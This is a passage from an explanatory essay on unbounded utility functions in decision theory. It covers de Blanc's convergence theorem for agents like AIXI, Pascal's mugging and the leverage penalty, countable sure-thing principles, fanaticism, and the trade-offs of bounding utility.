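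Wilkinson thinks a strong enough extension of expected value theory can compare these futures without giving up risk neutrality. Another option is a utility function that rises more and more slowly for very large gains and falls more and more slowly for very large losses. If it flattens quickly enough, the expected utility of Wilkinson's model is finite. But if the function is unbounded, Menger's argument applies again, because some other distribution over the value of the future has an infinite or undefined expected utility. The agent could avoid the problem only by giving that distribution a probability of zero.

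## Do expected utilities converge for an agent that considers every computable world?

A person making an everyday decision may be entitled to assume that nobody will ever offer them the Pasadena game, but this assumption is harder to justify for an agent that tries to rule nothing out in advance. In the standard theoretical model, such an agent gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, including worlds that contain a St. Petersburg game. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, none of its options has a finite expected utility.

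### The universal prior and AIXI

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the agent's observations. A hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2^(−K). This distribution is the universal prior, and K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable.

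K depends on the programming language. But as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), switching languages changes K by at most a constant and adds at most a constant number of errors when the agent predicts a computable sequence.

Hutter combined this prior with expected utility in 2000 to define an idealized agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all its hypotheses. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though others may do better in particular worlds. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because no algorithm can calculate K in general.

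AIXI's expected utilities converge because its total reward is bounded. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes a version in which each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, with γ below 1. The discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ = 0.99. Expected utilities may not converge if we replace these rewards with an unbounded utility function.

### De Blanc's theorem

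Suppose some program can calculate the agent's utility for any outcome. We can then write a second program that checks possible outcomes one by one until it finds one with a utility above 4ⁿ, and generates a world in which the agent gets that outcome. The search may take a very long time, but a program's weight in the universal prior depends only on its length, not its running time.

These programs differ only in the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to write in a form that shows where it ends. The weight of each world is therefore a constant times 1/n². If the rest of the program takes 100 bits, the constant is 2^(−100), and the worlds contribute as follows:

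| n | Utility at least | Weight | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.0004 |
| 60 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 291 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Every world from n = 56 on adds more than 1, so the sum is infinite. If the rest of the program took 1,000 bits, every world from n = 509 on would add more than 1, and the sum would still be infinite. If utility is also unbounded below, similar programs generate terrible worlds, which leaves the expectation undefined, as in the Pasadena game.

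The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a more general result. In the simpler version, de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers, which the agent has tested on finitely many inputs. A computable utility function then has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The later version, by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, under these conditions:

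- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
- Some program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
- Utility depends only on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions.
- For any number, some finite series of perceptions, compatible with everything the agent has seen so far, guarantees a higher utility, and a program can verify this.

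The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or +∞. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, it is undefined.

These conditions don't require the universal prior, so penalizing complexity more steeply doesn't make expected utilities converge. De Blanc's proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring those that never stop. As n grows, this number exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If the probabilities have a computable lower bound, one divided by that bound is also computable, so infinitely many worlds have a utility larger than one divided by their probability. Each of these worlds adds at least 1 to the sum.

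More evidence doesn't help either, because these worlds reproduce everything the agent has seen and only then deliver the prize. Because they deliver it whatever the agent does, they would cancel out of Colyvan's relative expectations. But other programs of about the same length deliver the prize only if the agent turns left, or only if it turns right, so a comparison between left and right has infinitely many huge terms on both sides.

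De Blanc considers the condition about perceptions the most questionable, since it is like caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about them. The theorem might not apply to a utility function of the world itself, but this is far from assured. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft by another writer, argues for the same conclusion from different assumptions, the first being that the universe runs on a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer).

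### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the problem a more everyday form in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. A stranger demands $5 and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation and its extensions. 3↑↑3 is 3^(3³), or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger. A short program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3, so the threat is only slightly more complex than a threat to kill one person. The threat's probability is minute, but far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

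Most of us would ignore the stranger. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that really did calculate complexities and multiply the resulting probabilities by the stakes, because such possibilities would outweigh everything else it cared about. The stranger might equally well kill the people if the AI does pay, but the two possibilities would cancel only if their probabilities were almost exactly equal, since any difference gets multiplied by the number of lives. The stranger's words are at least slight evidence for one over the other.

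*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses smaller numbers. The mugger persuades Pascal to accept a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger's promise will be kept, however generous it is. He then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have avoided this by refusing to assign the same probability to every promise. Earlier in the dialogue, he says he would trust a promise of 20,000 livres much less than a promise of 100. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky accepts that a simplicity prior can deal with Bostrom's numbers, and perhaps even with an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. That offer loses its appeal if the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits to specify. But for an offer to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰)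 to lose its appeal, the story would have to take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and it plainly takes far fewer.

A mugging doesn't have to involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give the mugger's story a much lower probability. If N people exist, only a few of them can each decide the fate of all the rest, so your prior probability of being one of those few should be at most about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It offsets the size of the promise, because N lives at a probability of 1/N have an expected value of one life, whatever N is.

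For the stakes we might face, evidence can easily overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this low prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and we can get that much by looking around a room.

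However, no human could receive enough evidence to believe that a googolplex of lives depends on them. That would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and even on Yudkowsky's highest estimate, a century of experience provides less than 10²⁷. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed you the machine that runs the simulation, you would still have to be certain that he was lying about the lives. Similarly, suppose a colleague found simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy and implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. You would have to reject the equations, however well they fit, because they would give people alive today too much influence.

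The agent may still act sensibly. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest then rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and paying saves a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that someone would pay while remaining almost certain that it does no good. He says he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. He admits that this is incoherent but excuses it by his limited computing power.

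This excuse is weak because the necessary calculation takes very little computing power. Suppose you put the chance of seeing the sky open at one in a trillion, and would give the mugger's story a 1% chance if you saw it. By the ordinary rules of probability, you should already give the story a chance of at least 1 in 10¹⁴, and a googolplex of lives at that probability is worth far more than $5.

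The penalty on the number of other people affected also doesn't apply when Bostrom's mugger offers extra days of life to Pascal himself. To cover such cases, the penalty would have to count moments of experience instead of people.

The 1/N penalty also does not make expected utilities converge by itself, because N has infinitely many possible values and each could add one life to the sum. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the complexity penalty. Each hypothesis then contributes about 2^(−K) × (1/N) × N = 2^(−K), and these terms have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem implies that if a prior makes expected utilities converge for a computable, unbounded utility function of perceptions and still allows every computable environment, no program can calculate a positive lower bound on its probabilities. This is because the penalty depends on how much is at stake in a world, and there is no general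 limit on how long a program may have to run to determine that.

*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* argues that even the combined penalty fails for someone who values all lives equally. Suppose there are N copies of you, and a genuine mugger approaches one of them and will kill the others if that copy refuses to pay. A policy of paying saves nearly N lives, whether or not you are the copy the mugger approaches. A defender of the penalty could reply that a world with N copies and only fake muggers is more probable, and that the same policy wastes a lot of money there. But a world with N² copies could contain N genuine muggers, each threatening N people, and this outweighs the world of fakes. A still larger world of fakes outweighs that one, and so on, so the total doesn't converge, like the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Hanson's argument limits how much influence one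 person is likely to have, but it doesn't make the expected number of people finite.

The leverage penalty still has defenders. According to *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The paper acknowledges that an agent with such a prior may still take some long shots.

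### Excluding worlds and discounting the future

An agent could avoid the theorem by giving some computable worlds a probability of zero. Yudkowsky considered the related idea of penalizing programs that need a lot of time or memory. But simulating lights on a painted backdrop takes far less computation than simulating galaxies, so an agent with this penalty might conclude that the galaxies aren't there.

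The agent could also limit itself to a finite list of possibilities, which always gives a finite expectation. But the right choice may then depend on which possibilities are on the list. In the example with the copies, paying looks better if the largest world on the list has genuine muggers, and refusing looks better if it has fake ones.

Shane Legg and Hutter exclude worlds differently in their measure of machine intelligence. They allow only environments in which the total reward stays below one, as *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains. This guarantees convergence, but only because it limits the total reward any world can offer, which amounts to bounding utility.

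Discounting future rewards makes expected utilities converge only if each reward is bounded too. Otherwise, a program can search for an arbitrarily large reward and deliver it at the next step. If rewards are at most 1, the discounted total is bounded, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts only about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one. This rules out discounting for an agent that is supposed to care equally about people at all times.

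### Bounding utility

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. If utility always lies between 0 and M, so does every weighted average of utilities. The bound also limits what a mugger can offer. If paying the mugger lowers the agent's utility by one unit, the agent refuses whenever the chance that the mugger is honest is below 1/M. An agent with a very large M can still be mugged, so its behavior depends on the value of M.

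Recent work on AIXI also leads to bounded utility, but for a different reason. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. It requires this function to be continuous, to guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t yields a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever yields 0.

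If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function must be bounded. If it were unbounded, utility would remain unbounded after at least one of the finitely many first steps, then after at least one of the second steps that follow it, and so on. Together, these steps form an infinite history. Utility is unbounded among the histories that share any finite beginning with it, however long, so the function isn't continuous.

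Bounding utility doesn't settle what the agent should do when a hypothesis stops making predictions. Some programs in AIXI's mixture do stop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than one. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, and assigning it to the worst possible future when evaluating each policy.

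The choice matters in one of their examples. An agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or try for 2 with a 50% chance each time that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), so the safe policy is worth 1. If a stop means death, with no further reward, the risky policy is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 in this example, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. Assuming the worst makes the agent bolder because even the lowest possible reward is higher than the zero it would get after death.

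Even an agent with bounded rewards and a universal prior may behave badly. Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of programming language produce what they call a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how an agent with such a prior strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it deviates from some arbitrary policy. If the policy yields enough reward, the agent never deviates and so never finds out that the belief is false. Changing the language adds only a constant number of prediction errors, but it can determine whether an agent that has to act ever learns.

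## Can preferences with unbounded utility be consistent?

An agent with unbounded utility can prefer some gambles to others without calculating an expected utility for every gamble. For example, it could accept that no number measures the value of the St. Petersburg game. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that such preferences are irrational because an agent that has them will sometimes follow a plan that is certain to leave it worse off. Many decision theorists give much the same argument against violating the sure-thing principle.

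### Lin and the second ticket

Their example is Lin, who ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected dollars. She also prefers any option that is sure to pay at least as much as another and might pay more. Lin owns ticket A for a St. Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 to swap it for ticket B, which has the same prizes but depends on a different coin. The ride costs $50, so a swap would leave her with B and a net gain of $50, and she sets off. (If she didn't prefer B plus $50 to A, the same story would work with the tickets reversed.)

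As she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116, so she keeps it. She would have done the same if B had paid a billion dollars. Either way, she ends up with A minus $50, although she could have had A by staying at home.

Lin would have stayed at home if she had looked ahead, but in a second version of the story, looking ahead costs her money. The owner of B plans to visit her, tell her what A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Whatever A has paid, Lin will accept, because B will then be worth more to her than any sum of money. But before she hears the result, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to cancel the visit. She could have kept the $50 by letting the owner visit and refusing the swap.

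Rhoda faced the same two traps when someone offered her free information about her lottery ticket. Like Rhoda, Lin could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. Russell and Isaacs call this "giving up", because decision theory would then guide only her first choice.

### The Countable Sure-Thing Principle

Lin obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, which we can extend to any finite list of possibilities by applying it repeatedly. She violates an infinite version that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. This principle applies to any list, finite or infinite, of mutually exclusive events that each have positive probability and together cover every possibility. If an agent finds B at least as good as A given each event, it must find B at least as good overall. If it also strictly prefers B given at least one event, it must strictly prefer B overall.

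Given any result for either ticket, Lin prefers the other. The principle would therefore require her to prefer A to B and also B to A.

She could reject the countable principle and keep the finite one, but the main arguments for the finite principle don't depend on the number of possibilities. One is that new information should not lead an agent into a dominated plan. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary, since nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything they might see. Another argument, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, is that you should surely take the advice of a friend who shares your beliefs and desires, has learned something more, and may only tell you what to do. A friend who knows B's outcome will always advise Lin to keep A, but she would rather commit herself to the swap.

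Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that rational agents may sometimes choose dominated options in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs separate two arguments for this. The first applies when every option is worse than some other option. For example, if you can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, you could always have named a larger one. This argument doesn't apply to Lin, because nothing dominates staying at home. The second argument is that Lin can't control her later self, so she is unfortunate, not irrational. Buchak offered this defense for Rhoda, and it works equally well against the finite principle.

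The reply is convincing against anyone who accepts expected utility theory because of money-pump arguments or the value of information, but it fails against Buchak, who rejects the finite principle too.

### No fair price

Lin's ticket also has no fair price, because everything she could offer for it is either too little or too much. Any sum of money is too little. If she owned a painting worth more to her than every finite sum, offering it would be too much, because the game always pays a finite sum and keeping the painting is therefore sure to turn out better than playing.

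Allowing infinite numbers as utilities doesn't help. Whatever utility we gave the ticket, by the same reasoning a guaranteed outcome with that utility would be strictly better or strictly worse than the game.

Russell and Isaacs prove that an agent avoids this problem if and only if it satisfies a version of the countable principle for gambles. The agent's utilities must then be lists of bounded numbers, which it compares like words in a dictionary, starting with the first entry. This allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. For example, Maggie can satisfy the principle even if she would take any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, over a guaranteed trip to the park. She can't satisfy it if there is an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good for her as the last.

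Russell and Isaacs are not sure they have found a true principle of rationality. They discuss a Methuselah who thinks that, for any chance above zero, some number of extra years of life at that chance is better than a dollar. They find this preference perfectly reasonable, but it leads him into the same traps as Lin.

### A gamble better than itself

Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, a result that long predates this debate. Goodsell (2023) explains in *Unbounded Utility* that Savage's last axiom, P7, requires the value of a gamble to lie between the values of its possible outcomes. Savage also counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an option. If utility were unbounded above, one of these options would be a St. Petersburg game, which is better than any of its possible outcomes. P7 forbids this, so utility must be bounded above and, by similar reasoning, below.

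One might blame this result on a badly chosen axiom. But in 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a proof that requires very little of Savage's system. It assumes no utility function and doesn't even require preferences to be complete or transitive. It has three premises:

- No gamble is better than itself.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. That is, the agent would give up each outcome for an even chance of the next one or a fixed baseline.
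- If we replace every part of a gamble with something better, the gamble gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

For Lin, the outcomes could be $1, $3, $7, $15 and so on, with $0 as the baseline. The second column below lists the prizes of a gamble, and the coin toss next to each prize replaces it.

| Probability | Prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0 | even chance of $0 or $1 |
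| 1/4 | $1 | even chance of $0 or $3 |
| 1/8 | $3 | even chance of $0 or $7 |
| 1/16 | $7 | even chance of $0 or $15 |
| … | … | … |

Lin prefers every replacement to the original prize, so the new gamble should be better. But it gives a 1/4 chance of $1 (half of the first 1/2), a 1/8 chance of $3, a 1/16 chance of $7 and so on, with the remaining 1/2 chance on $0. These are the probabilities we started with, so the gamble is better than itself.

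Lin might reply that gambles with infinite expectations can't be better or worse than one another. This doesn't help if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose she has a 1/2 chance of winning $1, a 1/4 chance of losing $3, a 1/8 chance of winning $7, a 1/16 chance of losing $15 and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss after it, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, the second −1/16, and every later pair is also negative, so Lin would refuse each one. If we instead leave the first gain on its own and pair each loss with the gain after it, the pairs contribute 1/8, 1/32 and so on, so Lin would accept every part. She must therefore deny either that a mixture of bad gambles is bad or that a mixture of good ones is good.

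### Leaving some gambles out

Both constructions use gambles with infinitely many outcomes, so an agent could keep unbounded utility and refuse to rank some of these gambles. Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* proposes to repair Savage's axioms this way. Everything that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies the new ones, which also allow unbounded utility. The new axioms give the St. Petersburg game infinite utility and a second-class status, and they exclude from the options a version in which every other prize is a loss.

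Kennaway compares this to the way mathematicians define the area under a curve. They start with simple curves and use limits to extend the definition as far as possible. They accept that some curves, such as an endless sine wave, have no total area, and they don't conclude from this that the real numbers must be bounded.

A reader objected that this is like escaping Arrow's theorem by excluding the elections that cause trouble. Arrow's theorem proves that no voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Some people give the excluded games a positive probability and have preferences about them, and the repaired theory has to leave those preferences out. Kennaway answered that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's do. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks utility must be bounded because Savage's axioms imply it, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide whether to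 play one of the excluded games.

A related proposal is to allow any utility function but only probabilities that give every option a finite expected utility. This keeps the ordinary axioms, because mixing two gambles with finite expected utility always gives another gamble with finite expected utility. An agent would need infinitely many mixtures to build the gamble in the table. But de Blanc's theorem showed that such probabilities are hard to find for an agent that rules out no computable world.

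Goodsell doubts that we are entitled to such probabilities. An expectation can diverge even if the chance that the bookmaker will pay shrinks towards zero as the prize grows, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If utility grows with the number of happy lives, the proposal also requires that number to have a finite expectation. Goodsell compares this to hoping for a finite expected mass of gold in the universe, which seems to be a question for physics.

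Frank Hong and Martin Smith would avoid the problem by giving a probability of 1 to everything an agent knows. If you know that a coin won't land heads a hundred times in a row, the prizes beyond that point have a probability of 0. Goodsell replies that you still become more certain of this when the third toss lands tails, which would be impossible if you had been fully certain from the start.

### Separability and fanaticism

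An expected utility maximizer whose utility is unbounded above accepts what philosophers call fanaticism. For any sure good and any positive probability, however small, it prefers some finite prize at that probability to the sure good. Some philosophers defend fanaticism with principles that don't mention utility, but Russell (2023) shows in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that these principles support it much less than they seem to.

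One of them is separability. If one option is better than another, it should still be better when we add the same distant events to both, even if we are uncertain what those events are. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, and we are choosing between one life for certain and a 1/4 chance of five. There may also be lives in a distant galaxy that we can't affect:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
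|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distant lives + one for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distant lives + 1/4 chance of five | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the four states are equally likely, the last row stochastically dominates the one above it. By separability, the 1/4 chance of five lives must then be better than one life even without the distant galaxy. With a million states, the same reasoning implies that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life. This is a small case of Russell's proof of a result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

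Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, which takes n tosses, and then tosses an extra coin. The table shows how many lives each of three gambles creates.

| | Extra coin heads | Extra coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 |
| Y | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 1 |

W gives 2, 4, 8, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, while X and Y each give 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same probabilities. W therefore dominates both. By separability, W here and a copy of W in the distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y are correlated so that whenever W gives 2ⁿ lives, both combinations create 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives.

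We could keep separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is enough to derive fanaticism. But we accepted separability because distant events shouldn't matter, and that reason seems just as good when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. We could instead keep separability for all gambles and deny that enough lives in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. Russell proves that fanaticism is then false, given modest further assumptions.

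### What research could tell us

The second argument comes from Wilkinson. Suppose we reject fanaticism and refuse some long shot. If we add to both options the good lives lived in the ancient Indus Valley, our uncertainty about their number can be large enough to make the long shot stochastically dominant. Yet whatever archaeologists discovered about that number, we would judge that the long shot was not better. It seems absurd to need years of research to reach a conclusion we can already predict.

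This argument relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would not be better than another no matter what we learned, it is not better now. Together with stochastic dominance, this principle refutes fanaticism. Fanaticism implies that some gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. If we take two independent gambles of this kind and make the second slightly better than the first, the second will still be worse than the first once we learn its outcome. This is Lin's problem again, so the premises of Wilkinson's argument contradict one another.

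The ordinary sure-thing principle does not refute fanaticism and can even support a form of it. Suppose an agent's utility is a CARA function of the number of happy lives, with unhappy lives counting as negative. A known number of distant lives never changes its choices, for the same reason that wealth doesn't affect a CARA agent's choices about money. Its utility has a ceiling, so it is not fanatical about gains. But its utility falls without limit, so for any sure loss and any tiny probability, there is a larger loss so bad that the agent would accept the sure loss to avoid that probability of the larger one. Under further assumptions about which outcomes are possible and comparable, Russell proves that every agent that obeys the sure-thing principle and ignores a known background is fanatical about either gains or losses.

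Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true and finds all the consistent positions strange. The results do remove one attraction of unbounded utility, which was that it seemed to follow from a few simple principles that hold without exception.

### A problem about possible people

Goodsell proved a related theorem in 2021 about a principle called Anteriority. Under this principle, two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing under both, and the same chance of each level of welfare if they do exist. Anteriority is close to the principle John Harsanyi used to argue for utilitarianism.

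Suppose a coin first lands tails on toss n, and a machine then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter, all with equally good lives. Every possible person has the same chance of existing either way, but the chances of each total are different:

| Extra people | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
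|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You choose red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
| You choose blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |

Choosing red replaces a 1/2 chance of no extra people with a 1/2 chance of two. If two more such lives make the world better, red is better, and Anteriority is false. The theorem assumes only that there are infinitely many possible people and that a few simple principles hold, including dominance and transitivity. It doesn't assume that value is unbounded. Goodsell concludes that we should be wary of arguments for unbounded utility that rely on principles like Anteriority, but thinks there are better arguments for it.

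If welfare is unbounded, judging options by each person's prospects can conflict with judging them by total welfare, even with only two people. Suppose a random number n has a 1/2 chance of being 1, a 1/4 chance of being 2, and so on. In the first option, Ann and Bob each get 2ⁿ units of welfare. In the second, a fair coin decides which of them gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ units, and the other gets 2. Each person has the same chances in both options: a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, and so on. But total welfare is always 2 units higher in the second option.

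### Giving up the countable principle

A reasonable decision theory can still allow unbounded utility. Goodsell constructs one, called DTU, that keeps completeness, transitivity, the ordinary sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. In DTU, every outcome has a finite utility, every number is the utility of some outcome, and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as a gamble. Goodsell proves that these assumptions are consistent together.

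The proof starts by comparing gambles by their expected utilities under a cap t, where any utility above t counts as t and any utility below −t counts as −t. One gamble is at least as good as another if its capped expectation is at least as high for every sufficiently large t. This method satisfies the sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance, and it gives the usual answers for gambles with finitely many outcomes. For some pairs, though, which gamble has the higher capped expectation keeps changing however large t gets, so the proof needs a further step to make the ranking complete.

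Accepting DTU means giving up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, and P7 with it. DTU also doesn't imply all of expected utility theory. Suppose a gamble pays n units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n. Its expected utility is 2, but every capped expectation is below 2, so the method above ranks it below a sure 2. An agent can therefore satisfy DTU and value a gamble at less than its finite expectation. Goodsell accepts this, because the natural argument for extending expected utility to infinitely many outcomes relies on the Countable Sure-Thing Principle.

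We must also give up the attractive idea that gaining one gamble and losing an equally good one should leave an agent no better or worse off, unless we accept, as Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane do, that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes can differ in value. Goodsell thinks keeping the idea doesn't justify accepting this, and it does seem very odd to care which of two fair coins decides a prize.

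Lin's preferences can thus satisfy a strong and fairly orthodox theory, but she will still lose $50 in Long Beach. As Russell explains, Luc Lauwers showed in 2016 that if utilities are unbounded, nobody can write down a ranking of all gambles that satisfies an axiom like Independence. Goodsell's proof shows that such rankings exist but doesn't specify one. Any agent who follows an explicit rule of this kind, including Lin, must therefore leave some pairs of gambles unranked.

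## What does an agent give up by bounding its utility?

An agent with bounded utility would avoid the $50 loss in the Long Beach example. If utility has upper and lower bounds, every gamble has a finite expected utility, so no gamble can be worth more than every prize it might yield. The agent can then satisfy all of Savage's axioms and the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The drawbacks of bounding utility appear in much simpler gambles, with only two or three possible outcomes.

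### Trading with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999, and each looks worthwhile. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

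Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such tickets has one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: a large enough finite prize makes up for any odds, however long. This is fanaticism under another name.
- Timidity: at some point, no finite prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability.
- Non-transitivity: one ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

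An expected utility maximizer with unbounded utility is reckless, but bounding its utility makes it timid. For example, the utility of x extra years could be x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

| Trades made | Years | Chance | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.5000 | 0.4990 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9901 | 0.9861 |
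| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9999 | 0.9939 |

The agent makes five trades and refuses the sixth. It would still refuse if the devil offered 10^50,000 years, because no prize can have a utility above 1.

Perhaps that is sensible if life becomes dull after 100,000 years, but the same problem arises for saving lives, where boredom is irrelevant. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. They then change the gamble so that in 99% of the cases where it would have succeeded, it saves ten times as many people, and in the other 1% it saves one person fewer. This looks like a clear improvement, and we can repeat the change.

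Suppose an agent assigns utility x/(x + 1) to saving x billion lives. It accepts the first 17 changes but rejects the 18th, which would raise the main prize from 10²⁰ lives to 10²¹ but give up one life in a case 99 times less likely.

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an example that seems even worse. You almost certainly live in a world with 10¹⁰ happy people, but there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that you are the only person. You can choose either an option that adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the other people exist or one that adds a single happy life if you are alone. If 10¹⁰ lives already bring utility close enough to its ceiling, an agent with bounded utility chooses the tiny chance of adding one life.

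How soon this happens depends on the shape of the utility function. With x/(x + 1), the big world would already need more than about 10³⁶ people. But every bounded function that always rises has a case like this somewhere, which is a good reason to choose one that flattens slowly. Barrett also worries that a bounded agent in an already good world might save 1,000 people for certain rather than take a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Our agent never does this, because the value it gives to the 1,000 lives shrinks at least as fast as the value it gives to the 10²⁷.

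### Asking an Egyptologist

A long-standing objection to maximizing average welfare is that whether it is good to create a new person can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects the average. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem.

Suppose our agent applies its utility function to the total number of good lives there have ever been, and the only past lives are those of ancient Egyptians. The agent can add 100 million good lives for certain or take an even chance of adding 220 million. It takes the sure option if fewer than 100 million ancient Egyptians had good lives and gambles if more did. The agent can't affect these people, but it needs to know how many of them had good lives before it can choose.

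If utility is a constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) function of total value, an agent's choices don't depend on background value, meaning value those choices don't affect. But CARA utility has no lower bound, and any smooth utility function bounded both above and below makes some choices depend on the background.

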